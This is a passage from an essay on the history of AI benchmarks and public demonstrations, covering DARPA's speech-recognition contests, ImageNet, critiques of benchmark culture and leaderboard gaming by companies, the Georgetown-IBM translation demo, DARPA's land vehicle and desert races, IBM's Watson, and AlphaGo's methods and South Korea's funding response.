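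In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed giving the grant to whichever team's program scored best on unseen data. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first competition two years later. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Wayne with restarting the funding and write that no other kind of programme could have won support in America at the time. So DARPA adopted the method mainly to protect itself. Campolo notes that this fits a wider pattern in the history of science, in which experts accept numerical standards when outsiders stop trusting their judgement.

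### How the common task method works

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania who used to run linguistics research at Bell Laboratories, has written the best-known accounts of the method. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) describes the course of a project as follows.

1. The organisers consult researchers, define the task in detail and publish a plan for scoring it.
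2. A neutral referee, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes the scoring software and releases it at the start.
3. Every team receives the same training data, such as recordings with correct transcripts, and a second set for practice tests.
4. The referee holds back a final set. On a fixed date the teams run their programs on it, and the software scores the results.
5. The teams explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another when they present their scores.

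The hidden data matter because a program can do well on familiar recordings by memorising them. The last step addresses Pierce's criticism, since even the losers learn what the winner did.

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words spoken

If someone says "do not send the report" and a program writes "do not send a report", one word out of five is wrong, an error rate of 20%. A program that writes "do send the report" omits one word and also scores 20%, although it has reversed the instruction. Researchers knew the measure was crude in this way.

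It was still good enough to settle an argument over whether hand-written rules or statistics worked better. In 1987, Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered a program based on hand-written rules. It competed against a hidden Markov model from BBN Technologies, a research company. This kind of model uses recordings to estimate how likely sounds and words are to follow one another, then picks the most likely transcript. The statistical program won narrowly, which surprised everyone. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical program won decisively. John Makhoul, who helped build it, told Koch and Peterson that linguists committed to theory had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

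Chess tournaments had also favoured calculation over human knowledge, and McCarthy thought computer chess had suffered for it. But winning a chess game has little practical use, while an accurate speech transcript is useful however a program produces it. DARPA also required competitors to disclose their methods, whereas the chess programmers McCarthy described had reasons to obscure theirs.

### What changed for speech researchers

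Some researchers hated the new arrangement, and one complained that it was "like being in first grade again". But the scoring software was automatic and public, so they could run it on their own. Liberman recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. A researcher could change one part of a program, see whether the score improved, and keep or drop the change.

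In a talk abstract published by AAAS (2011), the American scientific society, Liberman wrote that shared testing, which began as a precaution against fraud, had become an extraordinarily effective way to foster technical communication. He thought its most important effects might be lower barriers to entry and faster exchange of results. Many groups eventually took part without DARPA funding because access to the shared data and meetings was worth the trouble. Their participation added to the effort spent on speech research, though they may have given up other projects to make time for it.

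Liberman sums up 30 years' experience by saying that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit set by the task and the quality of the data. If the error rate starts at 40% and falls by a tenth each year, it is 36% after one year and about 14% after ten. No single year in that sequence looks like a breakthrough. Liberman says a 1% improvement was a reason to open the champagne, but a sponsor who wanted a famous victory would have found little to announce in most years.

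Donoho's more recent *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) separates the method into shared data, shared code and a challenge with a score. He calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility", because a newcomer can rerun the best existing program within hours and start improving it. The method is less useful if any part is missing. For example, the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of what its customers would like, and supplied data and a score, but competitors did not have to share their code, so others couldn't build directly on it.

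It is hard to say how much of the progress in speech recognition came from shared public tests. Interactive AI Magazine, introducing a history that Liberman wrote with Wayne, also mentions strong multiyear funding, growing collections of data and rapidly increasing computing power, which all arrived along with the tests. The contests of 1987 and 1988 changed expert opinion about a technique that had existed since the 1960s, so they are better evidence for shared tests than the long decline in error rates.

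### ImageNet in 2012

The ImageNet contest did the same for neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. By the early 2000s most researchers preferred other techniques. Neural networks were slow to train, and getting one to work took repeated attempts and much skill.

In the 2012 contest, a program could offer five labels for each photograph, and it made an error if none of them was correct. A neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, about two-fifths lower than the runner-up's 26.2%. People in the field celebrated improvements of 1%, so nobody could attribute such a large gap to careful tuning.

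AlexNet contained little new theory. Koch and Peterson describe it as nearly identical in design to LeNet, a network that Yann LeCun built in 1989. LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Its designers could train a network this large because they used graphics cards, which perform many calculations at once, and because ImageNet supplied about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Other techniques could not make nearly as much use of the graphics cards or the photographs.

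Research on neural networks surged the following year. The contest probably hastened this surge more than it caused it. Andrew Ng and his students had shown in 2007 that graphics cards greatly accelerated training, Google had founded its Google Brain laboratory in 2011, and results on other image collections and in language processing also favoured neural networks. But ImageNet gave people who disagreed about neural networks the same evidence at the same time, on a test they already accepted. Without it, the sceptics could have kept blaming the choice of data for several more years.

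### Koch and Peterson's three eras

Koch and Peterson give the fullest account of how shared public tests affected AI as a whole. They searched archives and interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA managers who introduced the method. They also used keywords in 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues, to estimate how fast researchers were publishing on each of five approaches.

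Koch and Peterson divide the history into three eras. From 1956 to 1987, rival schools built programs that manipulated symbols according to rules, and had no agreed way of deciding who was right. From 1987 to 2011, funders and then researchers organised the work around benchmarks, and several kinds of machine learning flourished. From 2012 to 2021, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, displaced most of the alternatives. They call the result a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single very productive crop.

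They found that benchmarking both sped the field up and narrowed it. Researchers could see immediately from a score whether an idea worked, without waiting for theorists to agree or journals to finish reviewing. But the safest way to publish was to make a small improvement to the current best system. A principal scientist at Apple called adding data and computation the "path of least resistance", because some improvement was guaranteed, while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable.

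Researchers also changed what they reported. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of a program's accuracy against the number of examples it had learned from. Readers could see which programs learned from little data, so designers had a reason to build them. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced these graphs, so a program could rank first even if it needed a thousand times as much data as the others.

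In a later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson describe a "symbiosis" between benchmarking and deep learning. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. Those networks were so hard to interpret that reviewers had trouble judging them any other way, so researchers relied even more on benchmarks. This explains the narrowing better than benchmarks alone do, because the field had used benchmarks for about 25 years before 2012, and in that time decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all had periods of success. The narrowing began when one technique could make use of much more data and computing power than the others.

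It also coincided with a change in who funded AI research. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on it in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Those companies already had the data and computers that deep learning needed, so they would have had good reason to favour it however research was evaluated.

Koch and Peterson's evidence that the other approaches suffered is weaker than their language suggests. They write that the alternatives "effectively faded away after 2013", and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, repeats the point. But Koch and Peterson's graph shows publication on the other approaches holding roughly steady while publication on deep learning soared. They explain in a footnote that they count a constant level as a decline because the field was growing so quickly. The other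 approaches' share of publications fell sharply, but that doesn't show that many people abandoned them. If there was a loss, it was in the newcomers who might have worked on something other than deep learning, and publication counts can't show what they would have done.

A narrower field is not necessarily a worse one, because researchers drop most techniques when better ones come along. In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to "alchemy" in an award speech. LeCun replied that keeping a weaker method because there is a theory for it is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Koch and Peterson answer that the older methods were often easier to explain and needed less data and electricity, advantages that accuracy scores do not measure. They think it is impossible to say whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than ordinary basic science.

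### A few datasets from a few institutions

A field that shares its tests depends on the people who make them. Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster studied this in their 2021 paper *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, which Koch explained in a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*. They looked at how about 130 research communities, each working on one task, used benchmark datasets in tens of thousands of papers.

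Many of the communities concentrated on a few datasets, increasingly so since 2015. About 12 of roughly 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use. These 12 or so were mainly companies and elite universities in North America, and most owed their position to only one or two datasets.

This is partly because a good dataset can cost millions of dollars to build. But the communities also made datasets for their own tasks and then preferred to borrow from elsewhere. Koch suggested that an author may avoid a dataset they know is more suitable because reviewers trust the familiar one. Researchers in language processing were an exception, creating more of their own datasets and borrowing less.

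Koch cautioned that his team had measured a risk, not a harm. Heavy use of one dataset can mislead a field if the data do not resemble the problem, but it also makes results comparable, which is the purpose of sharing it. The stronger worry is that a dozen institutions were in effect choosing many of the questions that everyone else worked on. Benchmark results cannot show whether those were the right questions.

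### Private tests and chosen scores

Once a ranking brings in customers or investors, companies have reason to influence their place in it. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of public leaderboards by Singh and colleagues, found that undisclosed private testing had distorted the rankings in favour of a handful of companies. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Position*, a conference paper on what AI loses by relying on benchmarks.

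Private testing can raise a score without improving a model. Suppose a company builds ten versions of a model, all with a true rating of 1,000, and their measured ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest measured rating will be about 1,015. If the company publishes only that result, its model appears 15 points better than an equally good rival tested only once. DARPA's teams had much less opportunity to do this, because the referee held the final data and everyone saw the scores at the same meeting.

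Companies can also choose which tests to talk about. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined 231 benchmarks that 11 model builders highlighted in 139 releases during 2025. Scores on many of them were presented as signs of progress towards AGI, with little attention to whether the test measured what its name implied. Several were described as broad tests of knowledge or reasoning but mostly contained questions on science and mathematics. The paper concludes that highlighted benchmarks work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". With so many available, a company can usually find some that make its model look good, which defeats the purpose of comparing competitors on a common task they did not pick.

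### Ideas that score badly at first

Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarking was unusually effective. They worry about ideas that lose on today's tests but would be valuable later. They borrow the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and became decisive for another, such as the jaw bones of early mammals that became part of the middle ear. An idea can find a second use only if someone keeps working on it in the meantime.

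Neural networks are their best example. Support vector machines, which sort items into classes and were easier to train, looked stronger on the tests of the late 1990s, so researchers moved to them. Researchers had also proposed neural methods for translation by 1997, but statistical systems stayed ahead for years, helped by accumulated software, expertise and tuning that a new approach had to match before it could look competitive.

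These examples also count in favour of benchmarks, because in both cases benchmarks eventually identified the better method. Lotfi and colleagues concede this for translation. They also cite a 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a way of producing realistic images by training two networks against each other. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and the conference accepted it even though one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough. We know about all these ideas because they survived, but proving the argument would require examples of ideas that researchers gave up for good, which nobody can list.

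Another example from Lotfi and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion than they draw. The attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh how words in a passage relate to each other, came out of research on machine translation and now underlies most language models. They credit a separate community of language researchers with its own standards, but translation is on Liberman's list of fields that adopted the common task method. It seems that a science needs many different contests, but it is less clear that it needs fewer of them.

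Lotfi and colleagues quote a comment by Recht that raises a stronger objection to Donoho's claim. Recht describes machine learning as a giant search that focuses on goals where "hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest. If he is right, successes would coincide with common tasks even if the tasks contributed little, because researchers can set up a common task only where they can score an answer.

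### Hardt's defence

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts nearly every criticism of benchmarks but still defends them, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should keep test data private, because people who check their scores repeatedly will adapt to the quirks of the test. Machine-learning researchers put the data online and checked their scores often. More than 15,000 papers reported results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. By the theory, so much reuse should have made its rankings meaningless.

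Image recognition models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and ImageNet's order carried over to many other datasets. In one experiment, researchers built ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping it the same size. They retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the ranking did not change.

The models did not keep the same scores on the new test. In this made-up example, every model scores lower on it, but anyone who used the old test to choose a model would still have chosen correctly.

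| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 79% |
| B | 87% | 75% |
| C | 82% | 68% |

Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. It is fairly reliable to claim that one program beats another at recognising objects, but a figure such as "90% accurate" means little outside the test. This is a strong reply to the charge that years of competition on ImageNet taught researchers only about ImageNet. It doesn't answer Koch and Peterson, because the ImageNot experiment compared designs that came out of the ImageNet era, and a stable order among those designs is not evidence about approaches that researchers had stopped developing.

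Hardt argues more broadly that anyone who accepts that AI has progressed must also accept that benchmarks have "in some sense, worked". Benchmarks were certainly central to that progress, but so were faster computers and more data. No comparable field had faster computers and more data but no benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how much the benchmarks contributed.

Hardt is also less confident about language models. They train on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a model may rank higher only because it has seen more material like the test. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

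Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average place across five tasks. Model A leads because it beats model B on three tasks and loses to it on two. Then model C is added, which comes last on the first three tasks but places between B and A on the other two. B now leads, although neither A's nor B's performance has changed.

| Leaderboard | Model | Place in tasks 1–3 | Place in tasks 4–5 | Average place |
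|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | A | 1st | 2nd | 1.4 |
| Without C | B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| With C | A | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| With C | B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| With C | C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B now leads, although A and B have not changed and C is the worst of the three. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way, and that rankings are more sensitive to such additions when the tasks are more varied.

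Tests also become less useful as programs approach perfect scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that programs now read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a benchmark from the 1990s, with about 99.87% accuracy, which leaves almost no room for improvement. By mid-2026, according to Lotfi and colleagues, the leading benchmarks had largely reached the same point. The usual response is to write a harder test, but that requires people who can tell whether the answers are right. Hardt considers using AI models as judges and finds that they favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this using a small number of human judgements, but when the model being tested is at least as good as its judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

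## The view that demonstrations serve their sponsors: translation, military vehicles and Watson

DARPA's speech contests gave researchers a common score and gave programme managers something to show the people who controlled their budgets. On the third view of milestone demonstrations, their main purpose is to impress such people. A sponsor has already chosen a direction because of politics, a budget or a machine it wants to sell, and it uses the demonstration to win or keep support. Researchers may well change course around the time of a famous feat, but on this view the feat is more a result of the change than its cause.

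This view is correct if sponsors made the important decisions before the demonstration, but not where money, staff or plans changed only afterwards, in ways the sponsor had not intended.

### Translating Russian in 1954

On 7 January 1954 an IBM computer in New York translated Russian sentences into English in front of journalists. The operator knew no Russian. The story made the front page of the *New York Times*. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes this as probably the most influential publicity machine translation has ever had.

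The program had a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules. One rule chose between two translations. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* means "angle" with the ending *-a* and "coal" with the ending *-ya*. The dictionary listed both meanings with a code that made the computer check the next item, and a second code on the ending determined which meaning to print. Another rule reversed neighbouring words. No rule could choose among more than two translations.

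The organisers picked sentences to suit these limits, leaving out questions, negatives and compound sentences. Most of the 60 or so sentences were about organic chemistry, but journalists preferred to quote the others, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The team had written dictionary entries specifically for those, so translating them did not show that the program could translate similar sentences.

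Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic but left convinced that a small practical experiment would achieve more than theory. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Dostert had been a friend of IBM's Thomas J. Watson since the 1930s, and a Defense Department official at the conference already expected the department to fund such research. Dostert chose Russian because the US government was worried about how little it knew of the Soviet Union. IBM was only beginning to develop computers for non-military work, and its new 701 rented for $15,000 a month. The demonstration therefore had a subject and likely sponsors before it took place.

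Georgetown still had to wait until June 1956 for official support, which came as a National Science Foundation grant funded by the CIA. Soviet interest seems to have prompted the grant. Soviet researchers had seen reports of the demonstration, and by early 1956 they had a prototype that resembled it in many respects. Dostert was also a good friend of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. Hutchins concludes that the demonstration succeeded in attracting funds. That is probably right, but it seems to have done so partly by prompting a rival Soviet project, an effect its organizers had not planned.

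The grant paid for more than 20 researchers. Within a few months they abandoned the coding used in the 1954 demonstration, so the demonstration had won support for the subject but had not settled which method to use.

Dostert had forecast that machines might be translating in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years". Ten years later the results were disappointing. The National Academy of Sciences formed ALPAC in April 1964 at the request of the National Science Foundation's director, according to the committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966). John Pierce, the critic of speech research, chaired it. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, quoted the committee's finding that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Research continued, but only a few American institutions still had projects by then.

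One of ALPAC's main arguments was that people had to edit machine translations heavily. The committee pointed out that the 1954 translations had needed no editing, while later ones from Georgetown did. Hutchins considers the comparison invalid because the 1954 system was a showcase built around a small sample of sentences. Dostert had staged the demonstration to raise money for the field, but 12 years later ALPAC used it to argue for cutting that funding.

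### Selling Strategic Computing to Congress

In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a programme to spend about $1 billion over ten years on microchips, parallel computers and AI. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe a dispute between two officials over how to win support for the programme.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund promising research and let the applications follow. He compared demands for a list of results to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had sounded out members of Congress and learned that $600 million or more in new money would require a clear, hard-hitting proposal. He insisted on military uses, target dates and milestones.

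Kahn gave in. Under the final plan, the Air Force would get an assistant for pilots, the Navy a system for managing battles and the Army a vehicle that could drive itself. Kahn had proposed an underwater vehicle, but the Navy was already researching those in secret. The Army got the land vehicle even though it had shown little interest in one.

Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked computer vision experts for a reasonable schedule. He found their answers far too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent to them". After they objected, he settled for dates he considered too easy and they considered too hard.

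### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA awarded the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. Other companies and universities were to supply better vision software, but most did not receive contracts until 1985 or later. Meanwhile, DARPA added a public run in May 1985, six months before the first planned run. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may have wanted the run to coincide with congressional budget hearings.

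Martin's engineers had no time for experimental technology, so they bought most of the components off the shelf. In May the vehicle followed a road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, roughly a slow walking pace. The rules allowed it to drive blind for up to a quarter of the way, and it steered by camera for 870 metres. In November it passed a harder test, which required it to go faster, take a sharp curve and turn round at a junction, all without driving blind.

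Seeing the road was much harder than expected. Shadows, dirt on the tarmac and the glare of the low autumn sun all interfered with the vehicle's vision. One program ran quickly but assumed that the road was flat. A second could handle hills but not curves. A third could handle curves but was too slow for the onboard computers. Martin focused increasingly on whatever the next milestone required. A subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles was so specialised that it worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot.

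DARPA had also intended the vehicle as a test bed for outside researchers. But Martin's staff ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, which left little time for anyone else's experiments. Because the milestones emphasised speed, the engineers neglected research best done slowly, such as how to divide an image into its parts. Charles Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University feared that the programme's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

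Carnegie Mellon got money for a van of its own, Navlab, which moved at ten centimetres a second in early tests. Researchers could try risky ideas on it because the press had not been invited to watch. A successor built in the 1990s reached 62 miles an hour using neural networks, a technology that Strategic Computing had discounted.

In November 1987 Martin's vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour and steered around plastic bins in the road. A review panel visited the next day, and one member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the project the following April. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle "stifled" the technology it was meant to advance.

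Their verdict is a little too harsh. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that DARPA's budget for image understanding rose from $2–3 million a year to $8–9 million when Strategic Computing began. Congress might not have funded the increase without the promise of a vehicle. By 1987 Martin was also using software from Carnegie Mellon, and a team from Hughes had used the vehicle for the first cross-country drive in which a machine chose its own route. The promise of demonstrations brought more effort into vision research, though much of that effort then went into preparing for them.

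The third view therefore explains why the vehicle existed but not how it turned out. DARPA had chosen the direction beforehand, for political reasons, but the schedule of public runs changed which programs the engineers used and which problems they ignored. The publicity did not win over the Army. The Navy's battle-management system did better with far less publicity. Naval officers tested the system during development, and it cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to 90 minutes.

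### The driving contests of 2004 to 2007

DARPA's next attempt at driverless vehicles also began with a decision in Congress. A defence act for 2001 set a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it had chosen driverless vehicles for its new power to award prizes partly because of this goal. The act referred to "remotely controlled" vehicles, but DARPA asked for vehicles that no human controlled, which were more difficult to build.

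On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert for a prize of $1 million. The best one travelled about seven miles. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) quotes DARPA's director, Tony Tether, as saying "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course". He wanted to spark interest in the field. Tether had an incentive to say this after every vehicle had failed, but according to DARPA (2014) the agency announced a second race the next day. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won $2 million. Carnegie Mellon won a third contest in 2007, on simulated city streets.

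Some of the groundwork for the 2005 race was 20 years old. William Whittaker, whose laboratory at Carnegie Mellon had modified the first Navlab van, led the team that took second and third place. But 160 of the 195 applications DARPA received that year came from teams that had not applied before. DARPA did not allow teams to charge their expenses to government contracts, so they had to find most of the money themselves. It spent $7.8 million plus the prize, less than the first phase of Martin Marietta's single vehicle had cost in the 1980s.

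DARPA also told Congress that the contest had inspired students to enter the field. DARPA had reason to praise its own programme, but what the competitors did next supports the claim. Google started a driverless-car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, later ran the project, which became Waymo. A less successful entrant, Team DAD, covered only 26 miles in 2005 but had built a rotating laser scanner with 64 sensors. DARPA reported that the team was looking for military customers. The team founder's company, Velodyne, later supplied scanners to much of the driverless-car industry.

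The military benefited less. Oshkosh, whose truck finished the 2005 race, developed an unmanned vehicle for the Marine Corps, but the armed forces fell far short of the goal for 2015. AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* describes a later programme that was still working on software to let driverless vehicles keep up with manned ones off road. The Pentagon did not become the main customer, which suggests that the contests did more than advertise a direction it had already chosen.

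The contests also made a single failure less damaging. Martin Marietta had avoided untried ideas because its vehicle was the only one, and a public failure would have embarrassed DARPA. In 2005, 23 vehicles started, so any one team could fail without harming the event. DARPA published every semi-finalist's technical paper, so the other teams could learn from both the successes and the failures.

### Watson

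IBM named its successor to Deep Blue after Thomas J. Watson. The company already had researchers working on question-answering programs, and it chose the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as the target after an executive noticed diners leaving their tables to watch Ken Jennings, a contestant on a long winning streak. In February 2011 Watson beat Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter, finishing with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. Watson ran on 90 servers of a model that IBM sold.

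IBM had commercial plans for Watson before the match. Clive Thompson reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in June 2010 that the company expected to sell versions of it within a year or two, and that its head of research wanted a medical one. IBM expanded these plans after the win. In January 2014 it announced a Watson division with about 2,000 staff and an investment of more than $1 billion. It started a separate health business in 2015 and spent billions of dollars buying companies that held medical records, images and insurance data.

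Medicine proved much harder than *Jeopardy!* A quiz clue has a short answer known to the organisers, so the team could test every change to the program against thousands of old clues. Cancer treatment has no such answer key. Experts can disagree, and patients' records are often incomplete. University of Texas auditors found that the MD Anderson Cancer Center had spent about $62 million on a Watson project without putting it into clinical use. In 2018 the health news site *STAT* reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations for hypothetical patients.

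In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics products of its Watson health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. Several of these products, including the imaging software and a large insurance database, had come from companies IBM bought after Watson's quiz match, so the sale was hardly a return on the technology that won it.

Watson's history up to 2011 fits the view that demonstrations serve their sponsors. IBM had the researchers, the hardware and the intention to sell, and it picked a contest that the public would enjoy. But a plan to sell some software then became one of the company's main bets, and Watson's quiz-show fame is the most likely reason that hospitals and investors took that bet seriously so early.

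### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on sponsors' aims. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Its main example is neural networks, for which researchers had the essential ideas by the late 1980s but lacked suitable hardware until companies developed graphics cards like AlexNet's for video games. By this account, the 2012 ImageNet result publicized a change that the games industry had already made possible.

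The land vehicle shows the same effect on a small scale. Martin chose a mediocre image processor because it was available immediately and one of the Maryland researchers knew how to use it. The best road-following program had to wait because the computers were too slow. DARPA had estimated that the vehicle would need at least 10 billion instructions a second, about 250 times what machines could execute in 1983.

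But sponsors can also pay for new hardware. Strategic Computing spent heavily on parallel computers, and IBM designed special chips for Deep Blue. Hardware also can't explain every success. The best vehicle covered 7 miles in the first desert race and 132 in the second, just 19 months later, when computers were perhaps twice as fast. DARPA described the second race, held in 2005, as largely "a software race". Hooker's argument is more useful for explaining which method wins than why anyone chose the problem.

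### What the sponsors had not decided

Sponsors' existing plans explain the subject of each demonstration well, and often its timing. The Cold War made Russian the obvious language in 1954, and the land vehicle was built because Cooper needed something that Congress would fund. Both demonstrations grew out of interest that already existed, so neither should be credited with creating it.

The driving contests are the clearest case of a demonstration changing plans. They gave Thrun and Whittaker large teams, a deadline and a public comparison of their methods, and they brought in outsiders like Team DAD whom DARPA had not known to fund. Without the contests, Thrun and Whittaker, who were already established roboticists, would still have worked on robots, and Google might still have hired some of the same people. Watson is a less happy example, since its win encouraged IBM to expand into a field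 where the quiz had given little evidence that the program would work.

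## Whether money, staff and methods followed the win: Go and video games

It is harder to tell how much was already planned before DeepMind won at Go in March 2016 and OpenAI won at the video game Dota 2 in August 2017. Two governments announced large AI programmes after the Go matches, and a lawsuit has revealed private emails that OpenAI's founders wrote in the weeks around the Dota win.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

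Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. The game has too many possible moves for a full search, and nobody had found a good formula for estimating who is ahead. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow down the moves and to judge positions. DeepMind built the original version in four steps.

1. A policy network learned to propose moves. It trained on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time.
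2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it to make winning moves more likely. This is reinforcement learning through self-play. The copy came to beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. A value network learned to judge positions. The improved copy played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from a single position in each. When DeepMind used many positions from the same game, the network memorised results instead.
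4. A tree search combined the networks during a match.

On each pass, the search follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not examined. It averages the value network's judgement of that position with the result of a fast, rough game played out to the end, then updates the average result for every move along the path. It chooses which move to follow by adding a bonus to that average:

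score = average result + prior × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

The prior is the probability that the policy network assigned to the move. DeepMind also multiplied the bonus by a constant, which is 1 in this made-up example.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average result | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.30 | 28 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
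| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

The program tries C next because it has explored that move very little. If that pass returns a poor result of 0.15, C's average drops to 0.35 and its score to 0.60, so the program goes back to B. After many thousands of passes, it plays the move it has visited most often.

This search is selective, like those of the early chess programs, but a low prior only delays a move instead of ruling it out, because the bonus for a neglected move keeps growing until the search returns to it. DeepMind found that the search worked better with the network trained to imitate people than with the stronger network trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider variety of good moves.

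| Date and place | Opponent | AlphaGo's result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015, London | Fan Hui, European champion | Won 5–0 |
| March 2016, Seoul | Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade | Won 4–1 |
| May 2017, Wuzhen | Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player | Won 3–0 |

AlphaGo played Fan in private, and DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. The Seoul match was public, with a $1 million prize that DeepMind said it would donate to charities and Go organisations, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

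### Doing without human games, then without the rules

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned without human games. It began by playing at random and used one network both to propose moves and to judge positions. At each position in a practice game, a search looked ahead and usually found a better move than the network had proposed. DeepMind then trained the network to propose the moves the search chose and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to train on. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played in Seoul by 100 games to 0.

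AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, it won 28 and drew 72.

All these programs needed the rules of the game to work out the board position after each move they searched. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the board or screen into an internal summary. Another takes a summary and a possible move, and predicts the next summary and any points gained. A third uses the summary to propose moves and estimate the final result. DeepMind trained all three together to predict the points, moves and results, so the summary could leave out anything on the screen that did not affect them. MuZero matched AlphaZero at board games and set a record on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

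Few practical problems come with an archive of expert play or a complete set of rules, so removing the need for each made the method more widely useful. But MuZero still needed a clear score and a very large amount of practice.

### South Korea's trillion won

Two days after the Seoul match, South Korea's government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won, or $863 million, in AI by 2020 (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, 2023). President Park Geun-hye described AlphaGo as a wake-up call at a "hastily-arranged meeting" (HeraldK, *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*). She said the country was "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI before it was too late.

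By then, the news that a computer could beat a professional Go player had been public for seven weeks. The government reacted after a Korean champion lost in the capital, so it was probably responding to the publicity more than to the technical advance. This is the most direct case so far of a feat determining when a sponsor announced money.

It is less clear how much of the money was new. The programme included a research centre backed by Samsung, LG, Naver and Hyundai, and Gizmodo reported at the time that the institute was already in preparation. A government is unlikely to have recruited four large companies in two days. McFaul and colleagues add that South Korea has directed resources into chosen industries since its first five-year plan in 1962, and that investment in its AI companies had risen almost every year since 2014.

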